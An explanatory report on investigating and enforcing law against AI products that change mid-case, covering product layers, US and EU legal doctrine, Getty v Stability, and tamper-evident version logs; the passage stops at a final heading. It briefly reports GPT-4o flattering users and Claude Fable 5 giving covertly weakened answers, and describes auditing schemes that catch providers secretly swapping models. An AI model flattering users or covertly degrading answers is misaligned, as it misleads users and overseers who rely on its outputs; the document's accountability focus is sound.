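# Enforcing rules against an AI product that changes during the investigation

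## What changes in an AI product, and what an investigator must establish

Companies can change an AI product such as a chatbot for every user at once, often within hours, because it runs on computers they control. Regulators and courts take months or years. By the time an authority tests the product, the company may have retrained the model, rewritten its instructions, added safety checks or withdrawn the product. Enforcement then depends on evidence of what an earlier version did. A version here means the complete state of the product at one moment: the model, its instructions, its filters and settings, and the data connected to it. The evidence may come from company records, stored conversations, old copies that engineers can still run, or tests that outsiders made while the earlier version was in service.

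In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy chain offers its customers a chatbot built on a model rented from an AI developer. On day 1, a customer asks whether she can take two medicines together. The chatbot says yes, although the combination is dangerous. On day 5, the chain adds a filter, a separate check that blocks or alters a request or an answer. On day 40, the developer replaces the model. On day 60, a regulator types in the customer's question and gets sound advice to speak to a pharmacist first. The regulator still knows almost nothing about the chatbot as it was on day 1, because at least two parts of the product have changed since then, and others may have changed without anyone outside the two companies knowing.

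### The layers behind one answer

Several layers produced the answer of day 1, and different people control them.

| Layer | Who can change it | How fast | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers that training fixes) | The developer | Long to train, about a day to swap | A release note, if the developer writes one |
| System prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) | Staff of the company that runs the chatbot | Minutes to hours | Usually nothing |
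| Filters | The developer or the company that runs the chatbot | Hours for a simple rule, weeks for a trained filter | A notice on blocked requests, if the company chose to show one |
| Retrieved documents | The company, or whoever publishes the documents | At any moment | The sources, where the chatbot cites them |
| Tools and connected apps | The company, the tool's owner, the user | Days | New features, rarely faults |
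| Routing between models | Usually the developer | Message by message | The model's name, in some products |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | The developer, the company, sometimes the user | At once | Little, apart from settings on the user's screen |
| Experiments on some users | The developer or the company | At once | Differences between accounts, for someone who compares them |

OpenAI showed in April 2025 how quickly a company can replace a model's weights. It rolled out an update to GPT-4o over two days, found that the new model flattered users and fed their anger and doubts, and restored the earlier model in about 24 hours. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had not drawn attention to the update and that its release notes had given too little detail.

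The identifier that software uses to request a model does not reliably show which model answers or how the provider is running it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes version drift, where the provider serves the same model differently, from product drift, where the identifier leads to another model or to none. On 8 October 2026, Google's changelog recorded that requests for gemini-3.7-flash now go to gemini-3.8-flash. The replies do not show the switch. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, existing conversations continued on newer models, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. A customer who reopens her conversation from day 1 to show an investigator what happened may therefore get her next reply from a different model.

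A system prompt is ordinary text, so changing it takes no training. OpenAI changed the prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce GPT-4o's flattery before the slower rollback began. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI blamed an episode with its Grok chatbot on an unauthorised prompt edit made at about 3:15 in the morning. Even a small edit can affect performance. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to its programming tool Claude Code that capped the length of replies. The company later measured a 3% drop in performance on one test, as it reported in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

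Outsiders can seldom read these instructions. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, called Anthropic the only major lab to publish the prompts of its chat products, and used the company's archive to build a dated history of the changes. But Anthropic's *System prompts* page gives only one version of the core prompt for current models. That version is used in some chats with web search turned off, and the prompts in other chats differ. The pharmacy chain would have written its own prompt, which no archive would hold.

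A company can make two products from one model by giving them different safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 with the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to vetted partners. After Amazon researchers found a way round Fable's safeguards, Anthropic trained an improved filter within weeks. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that this filter blocks the technique over 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, users see a notice and an older model answers instead.

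Another of Fable's safeguards gave no such notice. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the model gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development. Anthropic had disclosed this in a 319-page technical document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After protests, Anthropic said it would make the safeguard visible. While the safeguard was hidden, someone judging by the answers alone could not have told whether it had weakened them or the model was weak on the subject.

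The pharmacy's chatbot might also look up a drug database before it answers. If the database held an error on day 1 and its publisher corrected it on day 3, the product changed although neither the chain nor the developer touched anything. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025), a survey of how such products break down, holds that without versioned prompts, logs of what the system retrieved and traces of its tool calls, nobody can reliably reconstruct a result weeks or months later. Once a chatbot draws on users' own accounts, two people using it on the same day also no longer have quite the same version. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, for example, record that iCloud users could link their mail and calendar from 27 October 2026.

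An AI product can use more than one model in a single conversation. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the product may switch models when a conversation turns to sensitive or emotional topics (quoted in Willison, 2025). The switch is temporary and happens message by message. ChatGPT names the active model when a user asks, but few users will think to ask in the middle of a crisis. Routing can also fail. InfoQ (2025) reported that three separate infrastructure faults, at least one of them in routing, degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025 and at first looked like normal variation.

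Changes to settings leave the least evidence. Sampling settings control how varied the answers are, and are one reason the same question can get different replies. A reasoning setting controls how long a model works before it answers. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened two of ChatGPT's thinking-time settings on purpose and a third by accident. It restored the third on 4 February. An investigator who relied on the settings OpenAI meant to use would have been wrong about how ChatGPT ran during those 25 days.

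Even a date and time may not identify the version, because companies serve several at once. Before launching its flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users in an A/B test. Since October 2026, ordinary chats on most paid ChatGPT plans have run on GPT-6 Sol and those on the free plan on GPT-6 Luna, and many features reach users in stages. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a bank investigating one answer from its mortgage chatbot. The bank needs to know which model version was serving that channel at that time, which prompt templates and sampling settings were active, and how its feature flags (switches that turn a function on for some users) were set. For a similar hospital product, the paper notes that such details are often scattered across vendor documents, configuration files, tracking tools and email threads.

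### Four questions that investigators must keep apart

Complaints about a changing product tend to mix four questions: what the product did at the time in question, what it does now, which change caused the difference, and what the company knew. An investigator can prove the answer to one without resolving the other three.

The most direct evidence of what the chatbot did at the time is the output log, the company's stored record of requests and answers, or failing that, the customer's own screenshot. Either can establish that the chatbot gave this answer to this customer, but not how often it would have given the same answer to others. To find that out, an investigator needs either a large body of logged conversations or a snapshot, a preserved copy complete enough for engineers to run again and ask the question many times. The investigator can match the customer's conversation to the right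 snapshot using a version log, a dated record of every change and of which version gave each answer.

The regulator can find out what the product does now by testing the public version. Such tests are cheap and need no cooperation from the company, so investigators may be tempted to rely on them too heavily. A safe reply on day 60 may be due to the filter, the new model or luck. A dangerous reply would prove a present problem and make the customer's account more believable, but it would come from a different version than the one the customer used.

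To establish which change made the difference, an investigator needs a version log and re-runs that differ in one layer at a time. The pharmacy's customers used three known versions: the old model alone, the old model with the filter, and the new model with the filter. Running the old model with and without the filter isolates the filter's effect. The new model is harder to judge. If the filter already stopped the question on day 5, replacing the model on day 40 would not change the answers, and the new model might be just as dangerous as the old one without the filter. To find out, someone must run the new model without the filter, a combination that no customer used.

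Anthropic's trouble with Claude Code in the spring of 2026 shows how hard it can be to work out what changed in a product. Users complained that the tool had become worse, and the company eventually traced the complaints to three changes: a lower default for reasoning effort on 4 March, a fault introduced on 26 March that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and the prompt instruction of 16 April. Because each change affected different users at different times, together they looked like a general but uneven decline. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. The fault of 26 March took more than a week to find, partly because two unrelated changes, one of them an internal experiment, helped to hide it. Engineers identified the harmful prompt instruction by removing lines and measuring the effect. Anthropic had the code, the records and the people who had made the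 changes. A regulator with access only to the public chatbot would have had little hope of telling the three changes apart.

An investigator must establish **what the company knew** from complaints it received, internal test results, staff messages, the record of the launch decision, and testimony. Re-running the product cannot show what people knew. In its unusually frank account of GPT-4o, OpenAI reported that some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and that it went ahead because users in its A/B test liked the model. OpenAI also reported that the testers had not named flattery as the problem and that it had no launch test for flattery, which helps its case.

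Whether a company owes a penalty for a breach can depend on what it knew. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025) defines a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, so the test depends on the practice and its likely effect. But a company that breaks one of the agency's trade regulation rules owes civil penalties only if it knew that the rule prohibited its conduct, or if the circumstances fairly imply that it knew.

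### Investigations, lawsuits and the disclosure of evidence

An outsider can test the public product without anyone's permission. The company holds the logs, snapshots and internal messages, and there are two main legal ways to obtain them.

A regulator's investigation comes before any formal accusation. The FTC, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the United States, usually keeps this stage non-public. Its main tool in consumer cases is the civil investigative demand, a legally binding order to produce documents, objects, testimony, written reports or answers to questions. If the pharmacy chain kept no version log, the agency can still require a written report of what it changed and when, although a history written under investigation is less trustworthy than one recorded at the time. Recipients must certify under oath that they have handed over everything the demand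 covers. In its guidance to businesses, the FTC points to a court that sanctioned Amazon partly for wrongly withholding documents and cited an inaccurate certificate signed by a company lawyer.

If the agency then has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking or has broken the law, it can issue a complaint, which here means the formal document that opens a case. The company can settle without admitting liability or contest the charges before an administrative law judge. It can appeal the judge's decision to the full Commission and then to a federal court. The agency can also go directly to a federal court and ask for an injunction, an order to stop.

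In a civil lawsuit, the order is reversed. The injured customer first files a complaint in court, usually to seek compensation, and can generally demand evidence only afterwards. Each side must then hand over relevant documents and data, including material that damages its own case, with exceptions such as confidential legal advice. American lawyers call this stage discovery, and English lawyers call it disclosure. In American cases, the parties can also send each other written questions and examine witnesses under oath before the trial, and a judge settles disputes over how much a side must produce.

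When the product keeps changing, the evidence available depends on when someone starts investigating. A regulator that hears of the dangerous answer on day 3 could send a demand while the original version is still running. A customer who finds a lawyer on day 90 starts after both changes, and if nobody kept the earlier versions, no court can order the company to produce them.

### Why companies change a product in the middle of a case

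Change alone is weak evidence of bad faith, because AI products change often. Between 10 January and 11 March 2026, about the span of the invented case, OpenAI's model notes list nine dated changes to ChatGPT that could have happened without an investigation: three adjustments to thinking time, one to the system prompt, two updates to its fast everyday models, one new model and two rounds of retirements.

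Safety is the most obvious good reason to change a product. A pharmacy that learned of the dangerous answer and left the chatbot alone until the regulator arrived would preserve the evidence but endanger its customers. Security can be as urgent, as when Anthropic added a new filter after the Amazon report. Companies make many other changes to reduce costs or delays. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's reasoning effort because long waits made the screen seem frozen, and it began deleting old reasoning to make idle sessions cheaper and quicker to resume. Sometimes a government forces the change. When the US imposed export controls on Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality and cut off everyone, so the public could not use or test the model until 1 July.

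The company under investigation may not be the one that decided to change the model. Facchini compared the terms and documentation of five model developers and one hosting platform and found that stated notice periods for changes ranged from none to six months. In both cases where the promised notice could be compared with the notice given, the developer promised six months and gave three. No contract guaranteed a stable model, so the pharmacy chain might have wanted to keep the day 1 model and been unable to.

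A company can also change a product for several reasons at once. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that on 1 September 2026 Anthropic released upgraded models, cut costs for some users, adjusted its safety interventions and added privacy safeguards for business customers. An investigator who asked why the product changed that day would need a separate answer for each change.

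The suspect reasons for a change are narrower. A company may replace a version so that nobody can test it, delete the old copy once it expects a claim, or repair only what it expects the regulator to test. If the pharmacy's filter blocked only the wording in the customer's complaint, the chatbot would pass the regulator's test on day 60 but remain dangerous for anyone who phrased the question differently. Investigators can expose this by varying their test questions. To judge the other two, they must establish when the company learned of the complaint, what reason its staff recorded for the change, and whether they kept a working copy of the version they replaced.

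## Which version the law judges: past breach, present conduct and future risk

An investigator needs the day 1 version of the chatbot only if the legal rule makes that version relevant, which often depends on whether the rule covers past, present or future conduct. If a court can award compensation or impose a fine for something a company did, the case depends on the version involved in the breach, and later improvements cannot undo that breach. If a court can only stop what a company is doing or is about to do, the case depends on the version now in service and on what the company is likely to release next.

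The pharmacy chain could face both kinds of case. A customer who took the two medicines and fell ill would sue over the chatbot's answer on day 1, and her screenshot would be central evidence. A regulator seeking an injunction on day 90 might have to prove that the chatbot was still dangerous after the filter and the new model were introduced, and the screenshot would be of little use for that.

### Section 13(b): the breach must be current or imminent

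Section 13(b) of the US Federal Trade Commission Act lets the FTC ask a federal court for an injunction when the agency has reason to believe a company "is violating, or is about to violate" a law it enforces. The FTC has lost two large cases over those words.

In February 2017 the FTC sued the drug company Shire ViroPharma, alleging that it had used petitions to delay generic competition to its drug Vancocin and that buyers had overpaid by hundreds of millions of dollars. But the conduct had stopped in 2012, and Shire had sold the drug before the suit, according to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Limits FTC's Ability to Seek Monetary Damages for Past Conduct*. The FTC replied that Shire still sold other drugs and had the incentive and opportunity to do the same again. Troutman's *Third Circuit Affirms Limit on FTC's Authority to Sue in Federal Court* reports that the agency relied on the usual test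 for an injunction, a past violation and a reasonable likelihood of another.

The district court dismissed the case, and in February 2019 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed. It reasoned that Congress wrote section 13(b) so that the FTC could act quickly against ongoing or impending conduct instead of waiting for its own administrative proceeding to end. FDA Law Blog's *Third Circuit Hands the FTC a Stunning Loss* (2019) notes that the FTC did win one point, because the court held that this requirement is not jurisdictional. The court therefore had the power to hear the case, but the FTC had not alleged what the statute requires.

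A pharmacy chain that withdrew its chatbot before the FTC sued would be in much the same position as Shire. The agency could still open an administrative case, because such cases also cover past violations.

The FTC sued Meta, then called Facebook, in December 2020, alleging that it had kept a monopoly in "personal social networking" by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC also objected to Meta's restrictions on software developers who made competing apps. The claims about those restrictions failed in 2021 because Meta had lifted them in 2018, before the FTC sued, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms*.

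The rest of the case went to trial in spring 2025. By then Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at content from friends. Most of the rest went to short videos from strangers, which put Meta in competition with TikTok. The court's 2021 and 2022 opinions on whether the case could proceed had not mentioned TikTok. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025) because the FTC had not proved that the company held a monopoly at the time of the trial.

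The FTC had argued that a past violation should be enough if it was still harming competition. Judge James Boasberg replied that this might be a sensible scheme, but Congress had not enacted it. He also explained that the FTC's burden rises as a case goes on. To sue, the FTC needs only "reason to believe" that a violation is happening or about to happen. For a temporary injunction it must make a "proper showing", and for a permanent one it must prove that a violation is happening or imminent. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell called the choice of period critical to the outcome.

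Steptoe's *Musings on Meta* points out that the judge in the FTC's case against Meta assessed the market as it stood at the hearing, not when the FTC filed its complaint. That required up-to-date evidence. Midpage's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) reports that the court admitted evidence of market events from after discovery had closed, some of which the FTC tried to have excluded or discounted. In an AI case, the agency could spend two years studying one version of a product and then have to prove its case about another that its experts had barely seen.

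That risk has limits. *Meta* is one trial court's decision, and it concerned market power, which depends on rivals as well as the defendant. If a chatbot's dangerous answers are unlawful and it is still giving them at the time of trial, the company is violating the law now, however many times it has updated the product. A staff plan to remove the filter next month would be evidence of an imminent violation.

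Whether the violation has ended also depends on which practice the FTC challenges. If it alleges that the chatbot calls a dangerous combination safe, the filter added on day 5 may have ended the violation. If it alleges that the chain falsely advertises that pharmacists check the chatbot's answers, the violation lasts as long as the advertisement runs, whichever model the chatbot uses.

### Stopping after a case has begun

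US federal courts decide only live disputes, and they dismiss a case as moot when nothing remains to decide. A defendant could abuse this by stopping the disputed conduct when sued and resuming it after the dismissal. Under the doctrine of voluntary cessation, stopping makes the case moot only if the defendant shows that the conduct is not reasonably likely to return.

The Supreme Court set out the test in *United States v. W.T. Grant Co.* (1953). The government had sued because one man sat on the boards of competing companies, and he resigned after the suits began. The Court held that his resignation did not end the cases, because the defendants were free to return to their old ways and bore a heavy burden of showing that they would not. But it also upheld the trial judge's refusal to grant an injunction. To get one, the government had to show a real danger of repetition, more than the mere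 possibility that had kept the cases open. Judges assess that danger by weighing how sincerely the defendant intends to comply, how effectively it has stopped, and what its past violations were like.

In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), environmental groups sued the operator of a waste incinerator that was releasing mercury into a river in South Carolina. The operator came into substantial compliance with its permit after they sued, and later closed the plant. The Supreme Court said that a case like this becomes moot only if it is "absolutely clear" that the conduct could not reasonably be expected to recur. Even the closure did not settle the question, because the company still held its permit and the lower courts had not yet examined the disputed facts.

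*FBI v. Fikre* (2024) is closer to the problem of a changing chatbot. Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, sued over his placement on the No Fly List, and the government removed him during the case. An official declared that the government would not relist him based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this was not enough to end the case, because the declaration did not rule out relisting him if he did the same things in future.

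If the pharmacy chain told a court that its current chatbot no longer gives the dangerous answer, the statement would have the same gap, because it could be true and still not show how the next update would behave. A binding promise to test every new version on drug combinations before release would be stronger evidence, especially if the chain had already kept it through several updates. Deleting the old model would make its return less likely, but would also destroy evidence of what it did.

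Voluntary cessation would not have saved the FTC's case against Shire. The doctrine can stop a case from becoming moot, but it cannot supply something that the statute requires and the agency has not alleged. The filing date therefore matters. If the FTC sued on day 3, the dangerous version would still be running, and the chain would bear a heavy burden in arguing that the day 5 filter had made the case moot. If the FTC sued on day 90, the chain could argue that there was no current violation when the suit was filed. Even the day 3 suit might later fail to win a permanent injunction, since under the reasoning in *Meta* the agency must prove a current or imminent violation to get one.

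The customer's claim for compensation would survive all of this. The chain cannot make her injury moot by improving the chatbot.

### Getty Images v. Stability AI: proof for each version

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in the High Court in London in January 2023. Getty alleged that Stability had used millions of Getty's pictures without consent to train an image generator, Stable Diffusion. It also alleged that some of the generator's images copied Getty's pictures and that some carried Getty's watermarks.

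Getty dropped its claim over copied pictures shortly before closing arguments in June 2025. Stability had blocked the prompts that Getty said had produced them, and Getty acknowledged that the block had given it most of what it could have won, according to the High Court of Justice in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). In a follow-up judgment of December 2025, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the judge quoted a letter in which Getty's side said that the decision to abandon its claims also reflected "the impact of oral evidence". She dismissed the abandoned claims, but required the order to explain the circumstances so that nobody could later suggest that the court had ruled on those claims.

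As a result, no court has decided whether the earlier images infringed Getty's copyright in the UK. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks another rights holder might have a much stronger incentive to continue. Someone seeking compensation for past copying, for instance, would gain little from a block on future prompts. A block on Stability's service also could not affect the copies of Stable Diffusion that people had already downloaded.

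Getty continued with its trade mark claim over the watermarks. Both sides agreed that it had to prove its case separately for each version, because Stability and its research partners had trained them on different data and filtered that data differently. For each version, Getty had to show that at least one user in the UK had probably received an image with a Getty Images watermark, and it had to show the same for its other brand, iStock. Courts normally assess infringement as of the date the use began. Nobody could tell when each version had first produced a watermark, so the judge used the release dates.

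| Version | Release | Getty Images watermark for a UK user | iStock watermark for a UK user | Trade mark infringement found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1.1 to v1.4, through Stability's own services | August 2022 | Yes | Yes | iStock |
| v2.0 and v2.1 | November and December 2022 | Yes | Not proved | Getty Images, for v2.1 |
| SD XL | Mid-2023 | Not proved | Not proved | None |
| v1.6 | November 2023 | Not proved | Not proved | None |

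For the early versions, the judge could rely on users' posts, internal messages and Stability's concession that watermarks appeared to a "non-trivial" extent. One user of v2.1 had asked for images of a Japanese temple garden and complained that half of them carried something like Getty's grey watermark.

Getty asked the judge to infer that the later versions had the same fault, and she refused. Internal messages indicated that Stability had dealt with the problem before it released SD XL. Getty's staff and lawyers searched Reddit, Twitter and Discord but found no watermark that a real user had produced with SD XL or v1.6 after release. Getty's main watermark experiments produced none with either version. Separate experiments for the abandoned copyright claim produced four, but one of the prompts named Getty Images and the others copied or reworded Getty's captions. The judge did not think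 real users would write such prompts.

Better evidence may have been available. Stability had kept more than 243 million images made by users of its DreamStudio service. Its lawyers said transferring them would take 472 hours and storing them would be "incredibly expensive", and Getty did not pursue them. The judge held that Getty could have analysed or at least sampled the collection, and could not complain that the outcome might have been different. The court might have learned more from even a few thousand randomly chosen images, sorted by version, than from months of searching social media.

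Grouping the versions by number would have been misleading. It would have placed v1.6 with the models that produced watermarks, even though Stability based v1.6 on the architecture of SD XL and released it more than a year after v1.4. Stability's legal responsibility for a version also depended on how users obtained it. The judge held the company responsible for v1 where it offered the model through its own services, but not for the copies on pages run by the academic research group CompVis.

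Even when Getty proved that a version produced watermarks, the judge based her findings of infringement on particular images, since some watermarks were too distorted for anyone to recognise the brand. She made no finding about Getty Images watermarks from v1 because Getty had not argued the point for specific examples. She called her findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope". She also refused extra damages, partly because she could not find that the infringement was widespread or had continued after v2.

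Stability later gave the court an undertaking. Getty wanted the order to carry a penal notice, a formal warning of the punishment for disobeying it. The judge thought this unnecessary, partly because Stability had already retired all the relevant models. She also let Getty appeal on the separate copyright question of whether a model trained on protected pictures can itself be an infringing copy. Getty took that appeal to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

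Under the same approach, the pharmacy's customer could not use the answer given on day 1 to prove that the new model in use on day 40 was dangerous. Internal records might help the chain if they showed that staff had found the problem and tested a fix before the new model went live. But the fix would not be a defense to a claim about day 1.

### Replika: judging a service on a fixed date

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, avoided much of this difficulty by judging the companion chatbot Replika as it stood on 2 February 2023. That day, the regulator had ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data. It fined Luka €5 million on that basis in a decision of 10 April 2025.

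The Garante found that on that day in February 2023, Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for using personal data, had an inadequate privacy notice, and had no way to check users' ages, although it said that minors could not use the service. The authority fined Luka for those breaches even though the company had since made changes. It also examined the newer age checks to decide what Luka still had to fix, found them deficient, and ordered Luka to bring its processing into line with the law.

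A fixed date works well for things that an investigator can capture in full on one day, such as a privacy notice or a sign-up page. It works less well for a model's answers, which vary from one attempt to the next. If a regulator chose day 1 for the pharmacy's chatbot, a saved page could show whether the chain had warned customers to consult a pharmacist, but not how often the chatbot gave dangerous advice that day.

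### When an update counts as a new product

A separate question under the EU's AI Act is whether a changed system must be assessed again. The Act's heaviest product duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. The provider, usually the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must assess before release whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification".

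Under Article 3(23), a change after release is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. If another company substantially modifies a high-risk system, Article 25 makes that company the provider of the modified system.

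The pharmacy's chatbot would not automatically be high-risk, but it might be if it qualified as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. In that case, the day 5 filter could be a planned safety measure and require no new assessment, while the unplanned model replacement on day 40 would be much more likely to require one. A series of small changes is harder to judge because each might look minor even though together they produce a very different chatbot. A new assessment concerns whether the chain may offer the changed product and does not excuse what the old version did.

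The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers compensation for people harmed by defective products, and it expressly treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 Directive still covers earlier ones. Parties may dispute whether it covers a chatbot's bad advice, because it does not treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held under the old rules that a wrong health tip did not make a printed newspaper defective. The chain could compare its chatbot's answer to that tip, and the customer could reply that faulty software generated the answer.

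If the Directive applies, courts usually judge a product by the safety that people could expect when the maker put it on the market. But if the maker keeps control of the product afterwards, Article 7 extends the relevant time to the moment when that control ends. Being able to supply updates is enough to count as control. A company that runs a chatbot on computers it controls may keep control throughout the product's life, so a court could judge the version that the customer used even if the original release was safe.

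Under Article 11, a maker can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It cannot do so if the defect comes from software or updates within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. If the chain had launched a safe chatbot and made it dangerous with an update the night before the customer's question, it could not avoid liability by showing that the chatbot was safe at launch.

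Under Article 7 of the Directive, a product is not defective merely because a better product or an update already exists or comes out later. The customer therefore could not prove that the day 1 chatbot was defective just by showing that the day 40 model was better. She would still need evidence of how the day 1 version behaved, which a court could in some circumstances order the chain to disclose.

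## Version records kept by the provider

The customer's screenshot shows what the pharmacy's chatbot told her on day 1, but not which model, instructions and filters produced the answer. An investigator needs the company's version log to trace the answer to those components, much as an inspector uses a drug maker's batch record to trace a packet of pills to its ingredients and equipment.

The log's list of changes should record the full text of each new prompt or filter rule, who approved it and why. A separate short entry for each answer can then point to the right version, so the company needs to store each prompt only once, however many answers depend on it.

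### One answer, field by field

Engineers identify large files in version records by their hashes, which are short codes that software calculates from the files. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a tiny edit gives a different one. Under SHA-256, a widely used method, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

The entry for the day 1 answer might look like this, with invented values:

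| Field | Sample entry | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time and answer number | Day 1, 14:32:07 UTC, answer 20,417 | Which entry belongs to the customer's screenshot |
| Model weights | Hash 9c41… | Whether the copy that the developer offers for testing is the model that answered |
| System prompt | Prompt 12, hash 7be0… | Whether the chain's own instructions encouraged the answer |
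| Filters | None active | Whether the day 5 filter was new, or was already there on day 1 and failed |
| Experiment group | Group B, half of all customers | How many customers used the same version |
| Retrieved documents | Drug database, entry 881, latest edition | Whether the error came from the database or the model |
| Tool results | Customer's prescription list: lookup timed out | Whether the chatbot ignored her prescriptions or never received them |
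| Sampling and reasoning settings | Temperature 0.7 (how much chance affects the wording), low reasoning effort | Which settings to use when repeating the question to see how often the answer recurs |
| Last change | Prompt 12, approved three days earlier by the head of digital services to shorten answers | Who decided on the change, and why |

Suppose prompt 12 told the chatbot to answer yes-or-no questions in one sentence, and entry 881 correctly warned against the combination. The investigator can then suspect the prompt or the model rather than the database. Customers in group A still had prompt 11, so comparing the two groups' answers would help separate those causes. If the log did not record experiment groups, the chain could truthfully say that its standard prompt on day 1 was prompt 11, and the investigator would test the wrong prompt.

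The reason recorded for a change also matters. Shortening answers is an ordinary commercial aim, but if the entry links to a test in which prompt 12 dropped safety warnings, the entry is evidence that the chain knew of the danger and went ahead.

The chain cannot complete this entry alone, because the developer holds the weights and controls how the model runs. Facchini found that only one of the providers studied, Anthropic, unconditionally promises that a fixed model name will always refer to the same model. That promise does not cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. The providers' documents gave dates for replacing models, but not for changes to how the same model ran.

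A change in a model's behaviour under the same identifier could matter to a regulator. Facchini asked models to decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. One model, called under the same identifier a year later, still favoured founders from elite universities, but by about four fifths as much as before. The documents did not explain the difference. Facchini wants every response to identify the version that generated it. The pharmacy chain could then copy that identification into its own log.

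### Making later edits visible

A company that fears a fine might edit its log. Engineers can make such edits detectable by hashing each entry together with the previous hash and depositing the latest hash with someone outside the company.

This example of the method uses numbers small enough to check by hand. Each state of the chatbot is a number giving the day, the model and the filter (0 for off, 1 for on), so day 1 with model 1 and no filter is 110. Each entry's hash comes from adding the previous entry's hash to this number, multiplying the sum by 37 and keeping the last three digits. For the first entry, the previous hash counts as 0.

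| Entry | Number | Calculation | Hash | Hash if day 1 becomes "filter on" (111) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1: model 1, no filter | 110 | (110 + 0) × 37 = 4,070 | 070 | 107 |
| Day 5: model 1, filter | 511 | (511 + 70) × 37 = 21,497 | 497 | 866 |
| Day 40: model 2, filter | 4021 | (4,021 + 497) × 37 = 167,166 | 166 | 819 |

On day 50, a manager edits the first entry to falsely record that the filter was on from the start. The log still holds the hash 070, but the edited entry gives 107, so anyone who repeats the calculation finds the mismatch. If the manager also replaces 070 with 107, the day 5 entry no longer matches. To hide the edit, the manager must recalculate every later hash, and the chain then ends in 819 instead of 166.

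Anyone who controls the log can forge a chain in moments, so a chain alone gives little protection against the company itself. But if the company gave the hash, 166, to a regulator or notary on day 40, the forged chain will not match it. Cryptographers call the deposited hash a commitment, because the company can no longer change the records it covers without being found out.

A deposited hash exposes only edits made after the deposit, so a first deposit on day 40 would not expose an edit made on day 30. If the company deposits a hash every evening, it can rewrite at most that day's entries undetected. Each deposit also proves that the entries it covers existed by that date, so an investigator can distinguish a log kept since day 1 from a history that staff wrote on day 60.

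A forger could beat the toy rule by trying false entries until one gave the right three digits. SHA-256 has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible hashes, far too many for that search to work. The prototype in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* uses SHA-256 and stores each event with its own hash and the previous event's hash. A checking program replays the chain and reports the position of the first mismatch. *VCT* (2026) applies the same idea to chatbot conversations, linking each question and answer to the exchange before it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers hold, for the deposit.

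### What a sealed log cannot prove

Hashes protect an entry only after someone has made it. If the pharmacy's software recorded "filter on" while the filter was off, the chain would preserve the false entry. If an engineer changed the prompt through an emergency console that does not write to the log, the missing entry would leave no gap in the chain.

Tests of these tools have the same limit. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) reports that a hash-chained log flagged every alteration in 2,000 randomised trials, though Nakrani notes that this result follows from how hash chains work. The trials altered existing entries, so they could not show whether a company would enter the right facts to begin with.

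Investigators therefore need to compare the log with evidence that the company keeping it does not control. The customer's screenshot should match the log's entry for answer 20,417, and the developer's records should show the same model in use at the same minute. Consecutive answer numbers help reveal omissions if the company assigns them before anyone knows which answers will cause trouble.

Surprise checks can also make false entries riskier. Under the scheme in *IMMACULATE* (2026), a provider publishes a hash of its model in advance. With each answer, it returns a commitment to the scores by which the model chose its words. An auditor sends questions as an ordinary user, then reveals itself and immediately demands proof that the promised model produced the answers. Because the provider cannot tell beforehand which questions come from the auditor, it risks being caught if it secretly uses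 a cheaper model. The scheme cannot show why staff approved a change or what they knew.

Even a complete and truthful log does not make a product's behaviour predictable. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) describes two campaigns using language models available only through a provider's shared service. The researchers logged every attempted call with the time, hashes of the request and response, and whatever details the provider returned. The logs had no engineering defects, but both campaigns failed a reliability threshold that the researchers had fixed in advance.

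### What the EU AI Act will require

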